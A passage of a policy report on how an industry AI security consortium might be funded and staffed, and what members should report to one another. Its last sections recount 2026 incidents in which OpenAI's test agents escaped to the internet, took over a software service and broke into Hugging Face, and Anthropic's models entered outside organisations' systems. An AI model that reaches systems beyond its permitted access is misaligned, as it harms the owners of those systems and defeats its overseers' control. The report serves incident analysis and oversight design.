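At a 4 per cent return, an annual budget of $135 million would require an endowment of about $3.4 billion or a ten-year trust of about $1.1 billion. The endowment would cost 2.5 per cent of one year's combined revenue, which companies of this size can afford, though it is a lot to give to an untested institution. A trust has the advantage that somebody must ask after ten years whether the research is still worth paying for, but the donors regain their influence as the money runs down.

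| Arrangement | Illustrative cost of a $135 million yearly budget | What an unhappy developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual dues | $135 million a year | Leave at the next renewal |
| Levy of 0.1 per cent | $135 million a year now, and more as revenue grows | Leave if the levy is voluntary; lobby to change the law if it is compulsory |
| Endowment | $3.4 billion once | Refuse to add to it |
| Ten-year trust | $1.1 billion once | Refuse to refill it |
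| Mutual insurer that spends 5 per cent of premiums on research | $2.7 billion a year in premiums, mostly for insurance | Vote against the research as a part-owner, or look for insurance elsewhere |

The founders would also have to decide what to levy. Revenue is simple for a company that sells little except AI, but Google would have to say how much of its search and cloud income counts. Koivula and Tlaie instead suggest levying 0.05 per cent of capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. The money would go into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors of AI models, so that no assessor depends on the company it examines. Capital spending has since grown sharply. The four largest cloud companies planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*.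 If all of that counted, the same rate would raise roughly $360 million. But a levy on capital spending would fall on whoever owns the data centres, so developers that rent much of their computing would pay too little.

Wallsten makes the most developed case for an endowment. He wants frontier developers to give $250 million irrevocably to a new institute, which would spend about $12 million a year on 14 resident scholars and a programme of visitors. That budget assumes a return of nearly 5 per cent; at 4 per cent it would be $10 million. He argues that developers that pay every year keep permanent leverage, whereas donors to an endowment can neither direct the research nor retaliate against it. Developers would still have a reason to give, because all of them would suffer if a preventable failure led to a badly designed law or destroyed public confidence, and no single company could produce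 analysis that outsiders would trust.

Wallsten's precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta paid for it through an irrevocable trust of $280 million. Wallsten considers the trust a real legal separation, but he also thinks the board settled for reviewing individual posts because that was manageable. An endowment can protect researchers who ask difficult questions, but it can't make researchers ask them.

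Wallsten's institute would study governance rather than security, including how developers compete, whether companies' safety policies change their behaviour and which international agreements are verifiable. He says it should not need proprietary models or training data, just as the strategists who worked out nuclear deterrence did not need enriched uranium. The endowment would make the institute independent largely because it would not need this access. A security consortium would need access to members' systems every week, and a developer that had irrevocably paid its share could still withhold that access. Engineers, prototype hardware and computing would also cost far more than the institute's 14 scholars.

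The timing of the endowment is also a problem. Wallsten expects two or three developers and one or two foundations to make a small initial commitment. The institute would then hire a director and its first four or five scholars, and use their early work to attract donors to the endowment during its first two years. He takes this sequence from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre whose founders began with a summer workshop. But for those two years the researchers would be trying to impress the companies whose influence the endowment is supposed to end. A consortium could avoid this if developers signed a contract at the start to pay the full amount in instalments, regardless of the early results.

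Permanent funding could also make researchers complacent. Wallsten would have people with no stake in the institute evaluate it. If it had not influenced any policy or company decision after five years, he would redesign or close it. Five years seems about right for security work too, but the test should be whether developers have installed anything the researchers designed.

### A mutual insurer

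*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), published in Lawfare, proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which the developers would own as policyholders. The insurer would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research and development. Dattani, Trout and Kvist think lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, so no expert investigates what went wrong.

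Insurers have paid for safety before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. American insurers later backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for fire risk, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars.

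A mutual insurer would change what each developer gains from sharing a defence. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $1.5 billion of damage for which it would be liable, and a new method of containing agents would cut that chance to 0.6 per cent. Each developer that adopts the method saves an average of $6 million a year. Without insurance, the inventor saves its own $6 million and gains nothing when rivals adopt the method. If the five share all losses equally, the inventor saves only $1.2 million from its own adoption, but another $1.2 million for each rival that adopts it, so it has good reason to give the method away. Because the others share its losses, each developer also has less reason to be careful, so a mutual would need standards and inspections.

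American nuclear power is the main precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a joint pool. If an accident exhausted this insurance, every operator would owe an extra "retrospective" premium, no matter whose reactor had failed. Reddy, who writes a blog on insurance and AI, argues that this gave operators a reason to watch one another and helped create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect each other's plants.

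Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but operators founded INPO only in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which suggests that money was not enough to make them act. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board emphasises the fear that one company's bad performance would destroy public confidence in all of them, and credits INPO with improving both safety and economic performance. But INPO mainly inspects plants and spreads lessons from them, so it is better evidence for peer review than for pooled research.

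AI would also be much harder to insure. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, while the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, says the cover that developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". One obstacle is that a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not a flaw that hits many companies simultaneously. A mutual would not solve this by itself, because the nuclear scheme can spread a loss over more than 90 reactors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI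 developers, and they use similar methods.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes dividing the risk into layers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic, and the federal government would cover the most extreme ones. The public guarantee might provide enough cover for the scheme to work. But taxpayers would bear the losses from the worst accidents, and developers would have less reason to pay for research into preventing them.

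A mutual is also the least independent of these arrangements, because the funders own it. Its managers would want research that prevents claims, but would be much less keen on a study showing that a member had ignored a known danger, because victims' lawyers could use it to support claims. The proposal's supporters also have a commercial interest. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, and Trout is a research fellow there, as *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) disclosed. A mutual could sensibly contribute to a research consortium, but it should not run one.

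### Should a levy be compulsory?

A compulsory levy would deal with free riding directly. In the earlier example of three developers and a $30 million project, the other two gained nothing if one left, but under a levy none of them could leave. The levy would also protect the researchers, because a developer that disliked a finding would have to persuade a legislature instead of just cancelling a payment.

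Industry fees can raise a lot of money when companies have little choice about paying. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator that served as the model for the planned Standards Authority, had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its members, according to Tech Trenches. The same article uses FINRA as a warning, citing the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. This is a reason to doubt how strictly FINRA polices bankers, but it does not show that the fees were the cause, because a publicly funded regulator might have missed the same cases.

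The strongest argument against compulsion is that a government able to impose a levy can also redirect it. Wallsten notes that the US AI Safety Institute lost its original mission within about two years. A law could reduce this risk by fixing the rate for several years and sending the money straight to the consortium's trustees, bypassing the annual budget. Small developers would also complain, but exempting them would cost very little. If each company paid only on revenue above $1 billion, the illustrative levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would still raise $133 million, and a start-up with sales of $500 million would pay nothing.

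Australian farming offers a model that companies might accept. Producers pay compulsory levies on what they sell, generally at their own industry's request, and the federal government matches research spending up to a limit. Farmers have much the same problem as AI developers, because a better variety of wheat helps everyone who grows it, including those who didn't pay to breed it.

Even the prospect of being forced to pay can be enough to make an industry fund research. In the early 1970s, the US Senate considered taxing electricity to pay for a federal research agency. American power companies responded by founding and funding the Electric Power Research Institute themselves. AI developers currently face no such threat in the United States. The INPO adviser in the Los Angeles Times thinks the government can no longer intervene credibly, whoever is president, and that the large AI companies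 will have to build an oversight consortium themselves.

A compulsory levy looks like the better long-term arrangement, but rather than wait for one, developers could begin with a five-year contract that takes effect once companies with, say, 80 per cent of the industry's revenue have signed. No company would have to pay first and hope that the others followed, and members couldn't leave in the middle of a project. If the research proved useful, members would have a reason to ask for a compulsory levy, because it would make the remaining free riders pay.

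### Cash and model credits

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, shows why the form of a contribution matters. The government is paying £100 million in cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million, mostly in credits and access to their models. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* gives Anthropic's contribution as £100 million in credits, but the government's announcement gives it as "up to £100 million", which is a maximum, not a promised amount. Google DeepMind will contribute research collaborations and hopes to provide access to its models, with no sum attached.

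On paper, the two companies are supplying two-thirds of the £300 million. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, that a pound of credit costs its provider 40 pence and that the lab uses three-quarters of the credit it is offered. The companies' real cost would then be £60 million, and the government would be paying more than 60 per cent of the total. If contributions determine votes, counting credits at their list price would give the most influence to the member with the most expensive products.

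The cash would also be harder to replace than the credits. If a company withdrew its credits, the lab could spend some of its cash on a competitor's models, although perhaps not on those that developers offer only to trusted partners. Without the government's cash, the lab could not pay the biologists it needs for its vaccine work.

Credits can also influence which questions researchers choose, even without pressure from the donor. A researcher with £1 million of credits and very little cash will look for problems a language model can help with, even if a better freezer or another technician would do more good. The lab's backers have limited this risk by also providing a lot of public money. The government wants philanthropic donors to join later. A scientific advisory committee will draw on universities, industry and charities, but the government has yet to explain how it will work. Reid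 (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report, sees the lab as part of a British strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing government departments.

In biosecurity, the companies and the researchers have fairly similar interests, since a new vaccine wouldn't embarrass OpenAI or Anthropic. But a security consortium would often look for flaws in donated models, and a donor could read the usage logs to see which weakness the researchers were about to report. The contract would have to bar the donor from reading those logs, or the researchers would have to run the model on computers the consortium controls.

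Rival developers already support research that somebody else manages. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the fund, with an advisory board of outside scientists that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A consortium could go further and require members to pay their full dues in cash, accepting credits only on top of that and giving no extra votes for them.

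## How could the consortium hire researchers whom AI companies can outbid?

The consortium could match the salaries that AI companies pay their security and safety researchers, but it would struggle to match the company shares they also receive, which at the leading developers are often worth more than the salary. It could make up part of the difference in cash, borrow researchers whose employers keep paying them, or look for people who care more about the work than the money. Borrowing is cheapest, but a borrowed researcher's future pay depends on a company that the consortium may have to criticise.

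### What security and safety researchers earn

In September 2026 OpenAI advertised a job much like those a consortium would need to fill. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* would build controls for AI agents and then attack those controls to test them. The salary was $380,000 to $500,000, plus shares. Another OpenAI safety job, advertised in June, had a salary starting at $250,000.

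Advertised pay rose quickly during the year. In January, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered $315,000 to $340,000 for research on making AI systems safe. By March, Anthropic (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 for the same job. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, the top salary for an OpenAI job on the risks of self-improving AI was $445,000 in May. By June, OpenAI had raised it to $500,000. The companies may have widened some ranges to attract more senior people, but a consortium that fixed its pay scale in January would probably have had to revise it by summer.

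The non-profit METR has kept up with these salaries. Its 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $286,000 to $503,000, compared with $158,000 to $276,000 for a job it advertised in April 2025. The jobs were not identical, and the increase was not steady, since METR had offered research scientists up to $365,000 in 2024.

British public bodies pay far less than AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* advertised for researchers to attack the monitors that developers use to catch misbehaving agents. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of about £22,000 at the top grade. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered at least £250,000 in the same city. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered a security researcher about a fifth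 of Anthropic's minimum, on a two-year contract.

| Employer and job (2026) | Advertised salary | Shares as well? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety, San Francisco | $380,000–500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco (March) | $350,000–500,000 | Yes |
| METR, technical staff, Berkeley | $286,000–503,000 | No |
| Anthropic, alignment, London | £250,000–270,000 | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, London | £65,000–145,000 | No |
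| The Alan Turing Institute, security team lead | £70,179–85,000 | No |
| The Alan Turing Institute, security researcher | £45,505–51,465 | No |

Stock pay widens the gap much further. OpenAI's averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Fortune (2026) repeated. The average includes executives and early employees, so a typical researcher may well get less.

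Anthropic mostly grants restricted stock units, which are promised shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, over four years. Employees who leave early normally lose any shares that haven't vested. When Anthropic filed to go public, it reported $23.7 billion of these awards that it had yet to count as an expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic had 5,300 staff in September 2026, so this averaged about $4.5 million per person.

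The shares also gained value quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders to sell at $25.91 a share in April 2026. Its prospectus later gave an assumed listing price of $74. An employee who kept the shares would have nearly tripled their value on paper in about seven months, and no non-profit can offer that chance. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that even the chief executive, Dario Amodei, received only a small part of his 2025 pay as salary, $654,167 out of a package worth nearly $18 million.

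The best-known pay figures are much larger but less relevant, because such offers go to a few people whom companies expect to transform a product. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, summarising a 2025 TechCrunch report, describes $100 million packages for top researchers as "table stakes". Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up. Bonuses are a more realistic concern. According to CTech, OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off payments of several million dollars, and a developer that badly wanted to keep a security researcher could do the same.

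### An illustrative staffing budget

Suppose the consortium hires 100 researchers. They would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, roughly the top of the advertised salary ranges, or $150 million at $1.5 million each, which would also replace a good part of the shares. These figures exclude computing, hardware, support staff and payroll taxes. The illustrative levy that would raise $135 million a year could pay for the cheaper team and leave $85 million for everything else, but it could not pay for the more expensive team.

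The consortium could vary salaries so that it can make competitive offers for the few jobs that are hardest to fill. Ten research leaders at $1.5 million, 50 experienced researchers at $500,000 and 40 junior ones at $250,000 would also cost $50 million.

Recruits from developers would also want compensation for the shares they left behind, which could cost more than their pay. Compensating 100 average Anthropic employees at $4.5 million each would take about $450 million up front. A few very large awards may inflate the $4.5 million average, but accountants generally value awards at the share price on the grant date, so shares granted before the recent rise would now be worth more. Either way, the consortium can't buy out many people. It would be much cheaper for members to let departing staff keep their shares.

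### Permanent staff, secondment and fixed terms

Permanent employees would be the most independent, because their careers would depend on the consortium. Companies use shares to keep staff from leaving, and the consortium could achieve some of the same effect by promising, for example, $200,000 for every completed year, payable after four years. The payment could rise with a broad stock-market index, but it should not be tied to the members' share prices, because researchers would then lose money by publishing bad news about the members.

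Secondment costs the consortium much less cash. The member keeps paying the researcher and the shares keep vesting, so 30 secondees whose salaries and shares cost $2 million each would be a $60 million contribution in kind. Returning secondees would also bring back new methods, as they did at SEMATECH, so an AI developer would get someone who knew how to install the new defence. But members may nominate the people they can most easily spare, and a secondee earning $2 million could be working beside a permanent colleague earning a quarter as much.

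Some projects would need secondees only for a short time. OODA Loop recounts that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety testing and published the results. If a similar test lasted a few weeks, researchers could take part without changing jobs.

A fixed term with a right to return lies between these arrangements. The researcher takes leave from a company, spends two or three years on the consortium's payroll, and can then go back. The US government is trying this with its Tech Force, which planned a first intake of about 1,000 technologists. The jobs last two years, and some recruits are on leave from private companies (Defense One, *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*, 2025).

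Unvested shares nearly prevented the US government from recruiting the private-sector staff it wanted. American law forbids outsiders to top up a federal employee's pay for government work, and it was unclear whether shares that vested during government service would count. OPM, the government's personnel office, called this an "existential challenge" because nearly everyone it wanted to recruit from the private sector had pay of this kind. In February 2026 the Department of Justice advised that recruits could keep unvested shares they had earned through earlier work at the company. The advice assumed that they would take no part in any government matter affecting that company.

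Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that ethics experts and public-sector lawyers were still sceptical. Their concern is reasonable, because the recruit still has a lot of money that depends on the company's success. OPM says companies also nominate some of the recruits and help create routes back into private jobs. A recruit may therefore be hoping to impress a future employer while working for the government.

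The law on federal pay wouldn't apply to a private consortium, but its founders could use the same distinction between past and future work. Members would let staff on leave keep the shares they had already earned, but grant them no new ones until they returned. Members could pause vesting on the remaining shares, so that a researcher with two years of vesting left would still have two years left on returning. This would cost the member very little, but the researcher would wait longer for the money.

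| Staffing model | Who pays | Unvested shares | Whose interests the researcher may serve | What the member learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | The consortium | Usually lost, unless the old employer or the consortium makes up for them | The consortium's, with some temptation to please a future employer | Published results and whatever engineers explain on visits |
| Secondment | The member | Keep vesting | The member's, since it decides the next promotion | A trained person comes back |
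| Fixed term with a right to return | The consortium | Shares for past work kept; vesting on the rest pauses | Mixed, and closer to the member's as the return date approaches | A trained person probably comes back |

The consortium would probably need all of these arrangements. Permanent staff could lead the projects and test individual members' defences, while secondees could work on technology that every member intends to install, such as confidential computing. If 40 permanent researchers cost $750,000 each a year, 30 people on fixed terms cost $500,000 each, and members paid for 30 secondees, the consortium's cash cost would be $45 million a year.

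### Rules for conflicts of interest

The Tech Force rule on recusal would leave secondees with almost nothing to do, because they would have to avoid any matter affecting their home company, and almost everything the consortium did would affect all its members. A narrower rule would let secondees and people on leave work on shared projects but keep them out of any test of their own company's defences and any decision about publishing the result. They should also not see the raw results of tests on competitors, who would otherwise stop agreeing to be tested.

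Shares in an AI company can influence researchers who don't intend to return to it. A researcher with $4.5 million in one developer's shares would lose $450,000, close to a year's salary, if an embarrassing report cut the share price by 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his first shares would have vested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The consortium's director, the people who review its reports and anyone leading a test of a member should hold no shares in any developer.

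New recruits might be unable to sell their shares in AI companies immediately. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares when trading began on 19 November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A recruit could agree in writing to sell as the restrictions end, and not work on tests of that company until they no longer hold any of its shares.

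Members will also want to hire the consortium's best people. The consortium would be unwise to forbid this, because few researchers would take a job that barred them from most others in their field. But it could require staff to report any job talks with a member and immediately stop work on tests of that company. Someone who had recently led such a test could spend six months on other work, at full pay, before joining the company. At a salary of $500,000, the delay would cost the consortium $250,000, but it would still get six months of work in return.

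### Should a public-interest body join the pay race?

*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, urges universities and "mission-driven labs" not to compete with technology companies on pay. The essay first appeared in Nature in 2026 and was republished on Schneier on Security. It argues that companies overrate lone geniuses. In one study of papers published from 1900 to 2011, work by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. Schneier and Sanders would raise pay for students and junior researchers, limit it for stars, and attract people by offering intellectual freedom and a chance to serve the public.

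This is a good argument against spending a tenth of the budget on one celebrity. It applies less to the salaries in the table above, because every member of a good team, even a junior one, can get an offer from OpenAI. The essay's main example of a public alternative is Apertus, a freely available language model built by Swiss universities. Its makers chose not to compete with frontier developers, but a security consortium has to study frontier models and needs people who understand them.

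Schneier and Sanders also cite research finding that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. If that held for the consortium, it could offer $400,000 instead of $500,000 and save $10 million a year on 100 researchers. But frontier developers let safety researchers publish too, and the Anthropic job advertised in January included work on research papers. The consortium could therefore expect a large discount only if it published findings that a developer would suppress. Even the full 20 per cent would leave most of the gap in share-based pay between the consortium and AI companies.

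The UK institute had recruited roughly 100 people by May 2026, even though Anthropic's lowest advertised salary in London is 72 per cent above the institute's highest. It advertises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing time, opportunities to publish and no pressure to ship products. Its team that attacks monitors works on systems from both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so recruits can compare defences that employees of either company would not normally see side by side. Advertisements emphasise a job's attractions, and the institute has not published how many people turned it down over pay. Still, a consortium with good access to its members' systems could offer the same attractions on a larger scale.

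Some people also choose jobs out of conviction. Coxon gave up his shares, and in April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was ready to lead the US government's AI testing centre. The Commerce Department chose someone else while he was completing the formalities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Two people are weak evidence about hundreds of others. A consortium that already held several years' funding could promise recruits that they would not lose their jobs if the government changed its mind. It might also do well to recruit in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be able to sell enough shares that salary matters less to them.

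Many other employers will compete for the same researchers. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. Some of these laboratories promise researchers the freedom to pursue long-term questions, including safety, and as start-ups they can also offer shares.

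Paying roughly what METR pays, without trying to replace the shares that AI companies offer, looks like a reasonable compromise. A consortium that paid public-sector salaries would rely on people with unusually strong convictions or wealth, and it would probably lose many others once they had learned enough to be valuable to an AI developer.

### Would high pay drain universities and public institutes?

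The consortium could hire from lower-paid jobs, because the people who currently earn the least would be the keenest applicants. The Alan Turing Institute's security researcher could earn about seven times as much on a salary of $500,000. But hiring 20 people from the AI Security Institute would take about a fifth of the staff it had in May 2026 without making the field any larger, and IFP already thinks there are too few top researchers.

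Universities are losing AI researchers to industry even without a consortium. In a model based on nearly seven million papers, highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two very different groups, so it exaggerates the risk for academics in general, but it suggests that universities are losing many of their most promising young researchers. If one of them joins the consortium instead of OpenAI, more of their work becomes public, which benefits other researchers.

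The consortium could limit the damage by recruiting experienced security engineers from banks and cloud companies and teaching them about AI. It could also offer joint appointments, so that the academics it hires can keep supervising students. Supporting 50 doctoral students at $100,000 a year each would cost $5 million a year, a tenth of the cheaper staffing budget, and would help replace the people the consortium hired.

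### Could AI tools replace some of the researchers?

Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence on whether AI reduces the need for staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Yet its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300. Its revenue grew even faster, so it may have needed more people because it had much more work to do. The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful research.

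A consortium with a fixed budget would be under less pressure to expand, so it could spend the savings from automation on higher pay or more computing. The UK institute expects its recruits to automate attacks and analysis with language models, but it also wants people who can tell what an experiment does and does not prove. Suppose these tools let 50 researchers do the work of 100. The consortium could use the same $50 million to pay each of them $1 million, or keep salaries at $500,000 and put $25 million into computing. It would probably need to do some of both, because the people who can judge an AI system's results are also the people developers will pay most to keep.

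## What would members have to report to one another?

Members of a consortium would need to tell one another quickly when an agent reaches systems it should not, and when they find a weakness that other developers probably have too. The largest developers have already agreed to share some of this information, but the published description of their agreement includes no deadlines. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of what stricter rules could have changed.

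### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI told JFrog, the software's developer, the next day. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

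Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, then told the public a day later.

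That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found six in which models entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had noticed at the time. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

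Meta and Google also disclosed cases linked to Irregular's tests. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the disclosures after 30 July concerned the same problem, in a single test scenario that several customers had used. It does not name those customers or say when they ran the tests.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
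|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | About the same time | Nothing published | Dated account on 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software service | 26 June to 4 July | First alert on 27 June, full takeover on 5 July | JFrog on 6 July | Dated account on 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
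| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta and Google cases in Irregular's tests | Not in Irregular's account | Not in Irregular's account | Irregular confirms notification but gives no date | After 30 July |

### Would earlier warnings have prevented anything?

An earlier warning would most likely have helped in the Hugging Face case, but the people who needed it worked at OpenAI. In early July, the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how much the agents had been communicating with each other. A duty to report to other companies might have helped indirectly, because somebody would have had to gather the facts from May and June and present them to a senior person. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

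Telling JFrog was not enough, because the agents got out on 8 July through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had found. Only stopping the tests or isolating them much better would have worked. The evidence on the earlier signals comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

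OpenAI could perhaps have warned Hugging Face as well, because some OpenAI agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and its report doesn't make clear when staff learned of the account use. A warning might have made Hugging Face more watchful, but nobody can tell whether that would have kept the agents out.

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and needed only one more day to find all three incidents. If OpenAI had told other developers about its escaping agents at the start of June, Anthropic might have found its April cases about seven weeks sooner. It is unclear whether a warning would also have prevented a later case, because Anthropic gives dates only for the earliest ones. Anthropic might also have ignored the warning, since what OpenAI had seen by then was much less alarming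 than an attack on another company.

A warning could have helped Irregular's other customers only if somebody had known there was a problem. The only clear delay in reporting was between 24 July, when Anthropic had found all its incidents, and 27 July, when it says it notified Irregular. Irregular usually completes a round of tests in 48 to 72 hours, so another customer could have run a full round in that time, although there is no published evidence that one did. For the three months before that, a duty to report would have achieved little unless members also had to check for incidents.

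### What the developers have agreed to share

In March 2025 the companies in the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws. These include poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
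- Threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models. A member might share who the attackers are, what methods they use or what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning a model's ability to contribute to large-scale harm. The examples include biological weapons, cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

OpenAI's observations in May don't fit neatly into these categories. No outsider was attacking the company, and the agents' escape was more of an accident than a flaw in a product. A member could report such an escape as a capability of concern, but one that preferred to keep quiet could decide that it fit none of the categories.

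OpenAI later made a judgement of this kind about another incident. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the hijacking because it did not count it as a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The owner of a hijacked website would probably count it as one.

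The Forum distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from reporting, which a company does once to an authority after something has gone wrong. It is not involved in mandatory reporting. In its presentation to a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warned against deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis and against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal duties to report. Both concerns are reasonable, and the first is easy to address by asking for an incomplete report early and a full one later.

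The Forum has not published how much its members use the agreement, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI used it to tell anyone in May or June. Even a yearly count of reports and their median delay would help.

### SAFE and the proposed sharing centres

The most detailed proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Hugging Face and NVIDIA, drafted it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and reusable tests. No single company would control its findings.

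Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. A company would have to report such an event even if its agent mistook the real system for a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This rule would have covered Anthropic's cases, in which the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

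A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. It would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers would hear within 72 hours if there was a credible risk that their data had been exposed.

These deadlines would have been short enough to make a difference. If the alert on Saturday 27 June had counted as a near miss with the same deadline, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic would have had until 30 July, the day it published its findings anyway.

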